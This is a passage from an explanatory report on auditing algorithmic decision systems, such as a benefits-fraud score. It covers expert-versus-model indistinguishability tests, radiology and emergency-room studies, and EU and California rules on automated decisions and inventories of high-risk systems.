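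In the proof, queries help because the board can ask about easier cases and use the answers to check the program's predictions for harder ones, which would take the board too long to work out alone. Dwork and colleagues conclude that auditors should have at least query access. Their hard cases are mathematical constructions, so the proof does not establish how much a real auditor would gain. The practical argument is stronger for the benefits agency, because the auditor cannot submit the pairs without queries.

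Agencies have some reason to be secretive. When CalMatters asked the Californian department in 2025 whether it still used the algorithm, the department refused to say in case the answer helped criminals. A fraudster who could submit unlimited test claims would soon learn how to avoid a high score. That is a reason not to give the public access, but an agency can still give access to an auditor who has promised confidentiality.

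Even with access to the code, an auditor who examines only the software and its records can miss some problems. Dwork and colleagues note that auditors in their model have only the same finite description of each person as the program. Suppose half of a group of claims are fraudulent, but no feasible test of the recorded data can identify which. A program that gives every claim in the group a 50 percent risk would pass the audit, even though calling each claimant might settle most of the cases. The pairs avoid this problem because they start from situations that the auditor has described in full.

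### Differences nobody thought to write down

Auditors can write pairs only for differences they think of. In a focus group about the hazard method, one participant asked, "But how do we detect biases we don't know about?" One way to detect them is to study the judgments of people who may have noticed things the software missed.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 2,893 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Hospitals can use a nine-input score to help decide whether to admit such patients. The researchers grouped patients with identical inputs, so that no program using only those inputs could tell the patients in a group apart. Even within these groups, doctors were more likely to admit the patients who later came to harm, which suggests that they used information outside the nine inputs. The evidence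 is weak for any one kind of patient, because the 669 groups averaged about four patients each.

Larger groups are possible if the patients only have to be indistinguishable to the available models. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, define this with covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. Let X be a person's recorded features, Y the outcome, and F the set of models that an organisation could realistically use. A group S is indistinguishable, up to a tolerance α, if for every model f in F

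| Cov( f(X), Y | X is in S ) | ≤ α

Within such a group, every model's predictions are at most weakly related to the outcome Y. If the covariance between Y and an expert's prediction Ŷ is clearly above zero within the group, the expert has noticed something that the models don't capture.

The main theorem measures the possible gain. Within each group, a simple formula that uses only the expert's answer predicts better than any model in F, by at least four times the squared covariance, apart from a small allowance for α:

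E[(Y − γ − βŶ)²] + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ E[(Y − f(X))²] + 2α

E is the average over the group, and γ and β are numbers fitted to past cases. Errors are squared, so large ones count for much more than small ones.

Suppose the benefits agency has 1,000 claims that its models cannot tell apart, of which 400 are fraudulent. An investigator phones every claimant and flags 300 of the fraudulent claims and 150 of the genuine ones. If her flags were unrelated to fraud, she would have flagged about 180 of the fraudulent claims. The covariance between her flags and fraud is therefore 0.30 − 0.18, or 0.12. Without her flags, the agency's best prediction is a 40 percent risk for every claim, which has an average squared error of 0.24. With them, it can predict a risk of 67 percent for the claims she flagged and 18 percent for the others, which reduces the error to about 0.18. The theorem guarantees a reduction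 of at least 4 × 0.12², or about 0.058, if α is close to zero.

A second theorem shows that if a yes-or-no model in F accounted for everything her answers reveal about fraud, the covariance would be at most √(α/2). With α at 0.002, that limit is about 0.03, far below her covariance of 0.12. The agency would therefore lose information by replacing her with any model in F, though a more powerful model outside F might do as well as she does.

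Alur, Raghavan and Shah tried the test on 500 chest X-rays, comparing three radiologists with eight leading algorithms from a public competition at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and algorithms performed about equally well. But for 148 patients (29.6 percent), all eight algorithms answered that the lung had collapsed. In that group, all three radiologists' answers correlated more closely with the true diagnosis than any algorithm's did.

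This does not mean that the radiologists made fewer mistakes. The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The algorithms answered "yes" every time, so they got 106 right. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, giving 107 correct answers. The other two got 97 and 107 right.

A hospital could learn more by combining the two. In this group, 72 percent of patients had the condition. The rate was 79 percent among patients for whom the first radiologist said "yes" and 49 percent among those for whom the same radiologist said "no". A hospital could use this difference to decide whom to examine again. Whether it should simply follow the radiologist depends on how much worse it is to miss a collapsed lung than to raise a false alarm.

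The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so whatever they noticed was in the image, and the algorithms had it but did not use it. In the emergency room, doctors could examine the patients and may have relied on things that nobody had recorded. The test shows that the models are missing something, but the auditor still has to find out why. The X-ray result may also partly reflect habits that radiologists share, since the "true" diagnosis was the majority view of five other radiologists.

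A more basic limit is that the test needs a recorded outcome. The agency eventually learns whether many claims were fraudulent, although a genuine claimant who gives up may look like a fraudster in its files. Alur and colleagues also caution that their framework does not cover predictions that change the outcome, and stopping someone's benefit may well change it.

Violations of consent or dignity usually leave no outcome to record. Suppose an agency tells a claimant's former employer that it suspects her of fraud, even though her caseworker thinks this would humiliate her. Nothing in her file will later establish whether the agency wronged her. Complaints are a poor substitute because people often never find out what an agency did with their information. To check whether the agency respected consent and dignity, the auditor has to use the pairs and talk to claimants.

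### Choosing a remedy

The shelter problem is a good candidate for an extra feature, because the agency can compare addresses with a list of shelters without collecting new information about any claimant. The woman who moved is a harder case, because sending her answer to the fraud software would tell more staff about the violence. The agency could instead add a field for a safe postal address and let any claimant use it without giving a reason. It would still have to phone her on a number it already trusted to confirm that the claim was hers. The agency already has the information it needs about the patient in hospital and only has to change its instructions.

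A cautious default would be to keep paying everyone until staff have asked for an explanation. Suppose the agency flags 1,000 claims, of which 550 are genuine, the benefit is $300 a week and each check takes two weeks. Paying during the checks would give $270,000 to fraudulent claimants, and the agency might never recover much of it. Pausing payments would delay $330,000 owed to genuine claimants, many of whom have no other income. Shortening each check to three days would reduce both figures by nearly 80 percent.

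A remedy can also change how people behave, which Selbst and colleagues call the ripple effect trap. If the system never flags claims from shelters, fraudsters will start using shelters' addresses. The auditor should therefore rerun the pairs after the change and again several months later. Regulators are now doing a similar check on whether a recall fixed Waymo's problem with school buses.

Selbst and colleagues use the term "solutionism trap" for overlooking the possibility that the best answer does not involve technology. If the agency can find no action that is acceptable in both situations and no acceptable way to record the difference between them, it should probably not automate the decision. Claims involving domestic violence may be like this, because the right response depends on details that people will share only with someone they trust.

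Giving the decision to a person helps only if that person can learn facts the software lacks and act on them. California's prison system uses two scoring tools that differ in this respect. One, COMPAS, assesses prisoners' needs. According to the California Department of Technology, staff can override a COMPAS score if they think it does not reflect the prisoner's situation, for example because a very old crime raised it. The other tool predicts new arrests from criminal history, age and gender, and the prison department cannot change its automated scores. A prisoner who wants to appeal has to contact the county that reported the criminal record. That may correct a false entry, but it does not make the score account for facts the tool leaves out.

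### European law on scores

An agency has little incentive to look for its own omissions, so it matters who can make it look. In the European Union, individuals can go to court under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. Where the law permits automated decisions, people can generally ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. A shelter resident with a high fraud score could then explain to an official that the address is a shelter. The ruling helps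 people add missing facts to their own cases, but it does not require an agency to change its form for everyone else.

A second ruling, in February 2025, concerned a mobile phone company that had refused someone a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the person was entitled to a clear explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had used their personal data to reach the result. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the court suggested that explaining how far different data would have changed the result might be. Such an explanation amounts to a small paired test. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much to disclose.

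This ruling is more directly relevant to the choice of representation, because a person who learns which facts a score uses can notice that an important one is missing. The GDPR also gives people the right to have incomplete data about them completed. People need time and knowledge to use either right, and each case concerns a single person.

The EU's AI Act puts more of the work on organisations. Article 27 requires public bodies, and some private ones such as lenders, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use certain high-risk systems. They must describe how they will use the system, who it is likely to affect, what harm it could do, how people will oversee it and how the organisation will respond if something goes wrong. These requirements are mainly about outcomes. An agency could report that the score might wrongly delay payments to homeless people and still not discover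 that its form has no question about shelters.

Article 10 comes closer to addressing the choice of representation. It requires developers of high-risk systems trained on data to state what they assume the data measure and represent, and to identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance with the Act. A developer who took this seriously would have to ask whether two people sharing an address is good evidence of fraud.

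The EU AI Act's rules for benefits and credit scores, including Articles 10 and 27, are not yet in force. National Law Review reports that an amendment in July 2026 moved their starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the same new date. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment also extends the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. Auditors need some data on disability and ethnic origin to check whether a system treats people differently because of them, so this change could make such checks easier.

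### California's list of systems

Before anyone can audit a system, they have to know it exists. A 2023 California law requires the state's technology department to publish a yearly inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The law defines these as systems that assist or replace human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as those about jobs, housing or health care.

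The first inventory, which CalMatters reported on in May 2025, listed no systems. The prison and unemployment departments had replied that they used none, although their scoring tools were publicly known. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, said that agencies interpret the law for themselves and that he knows only what they report.

The 2026 inventory lists six systems in use, including the unemployment fraud software and three tools in the prison system. Johnson points out in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI* that agencies had used some of them for years. The technology department found more this time because it met with agencies and questioned them about their answers. Four of the 182 agencies it surveyed reported a high-risk system. Another six reported systems but later withdrew those reports after deciding the systems did not meet the definition.

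The law still leaves that decision to each agency. In CalMatters' *Why California’s AI transparency law for state government use* (2026), the researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson object that nobody verifies the answers and agencies face no penalty for leaving something out. They name two systems missing from the list, one that has led to cuts in home care for disabled people and one that predicts the health risks of people on the state's medical insurance programme. The law also does not cover the courts, the University of California or local governments. Copeland and Glaberson argue that this kind of transparency makes automated decisions seem normal without controlling them. That is a fair criticism of the first inventory, but claimants and journalists can at least learn from the second what the fraud software is called and what it does.

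The inventory only partly documents the choice of representation. The law requires agencies to list the categories of data a system uses (Justia, *2024 California Code*, 2024). A claimant can learn from the entry on the fraud software that it uses the location of mobile devices, but not whether it distinguishes a shelter from any other address, because "address" covers both. The checks the unemployment department describes, such as counting false positives and reviewing how cases ended, concern outcomes.

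California is also trying to make outside scrutiny more reliable. In 2026 it adopted what the governor's office calls the country's first standards for independent audits and assessments of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The legislature has passed a separate bill on workplace discipline and dismissals, which was awaiting the governor's decision in mid-September. Under the bill, employers who relied mainly on an automated system would need a person to corroborate its output, and would have to describe the data behind the decision if the worker asked (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). A worker who saw that description could point out that her sick leave was missing, and the person who had to corroborate the output would have a reason to check.
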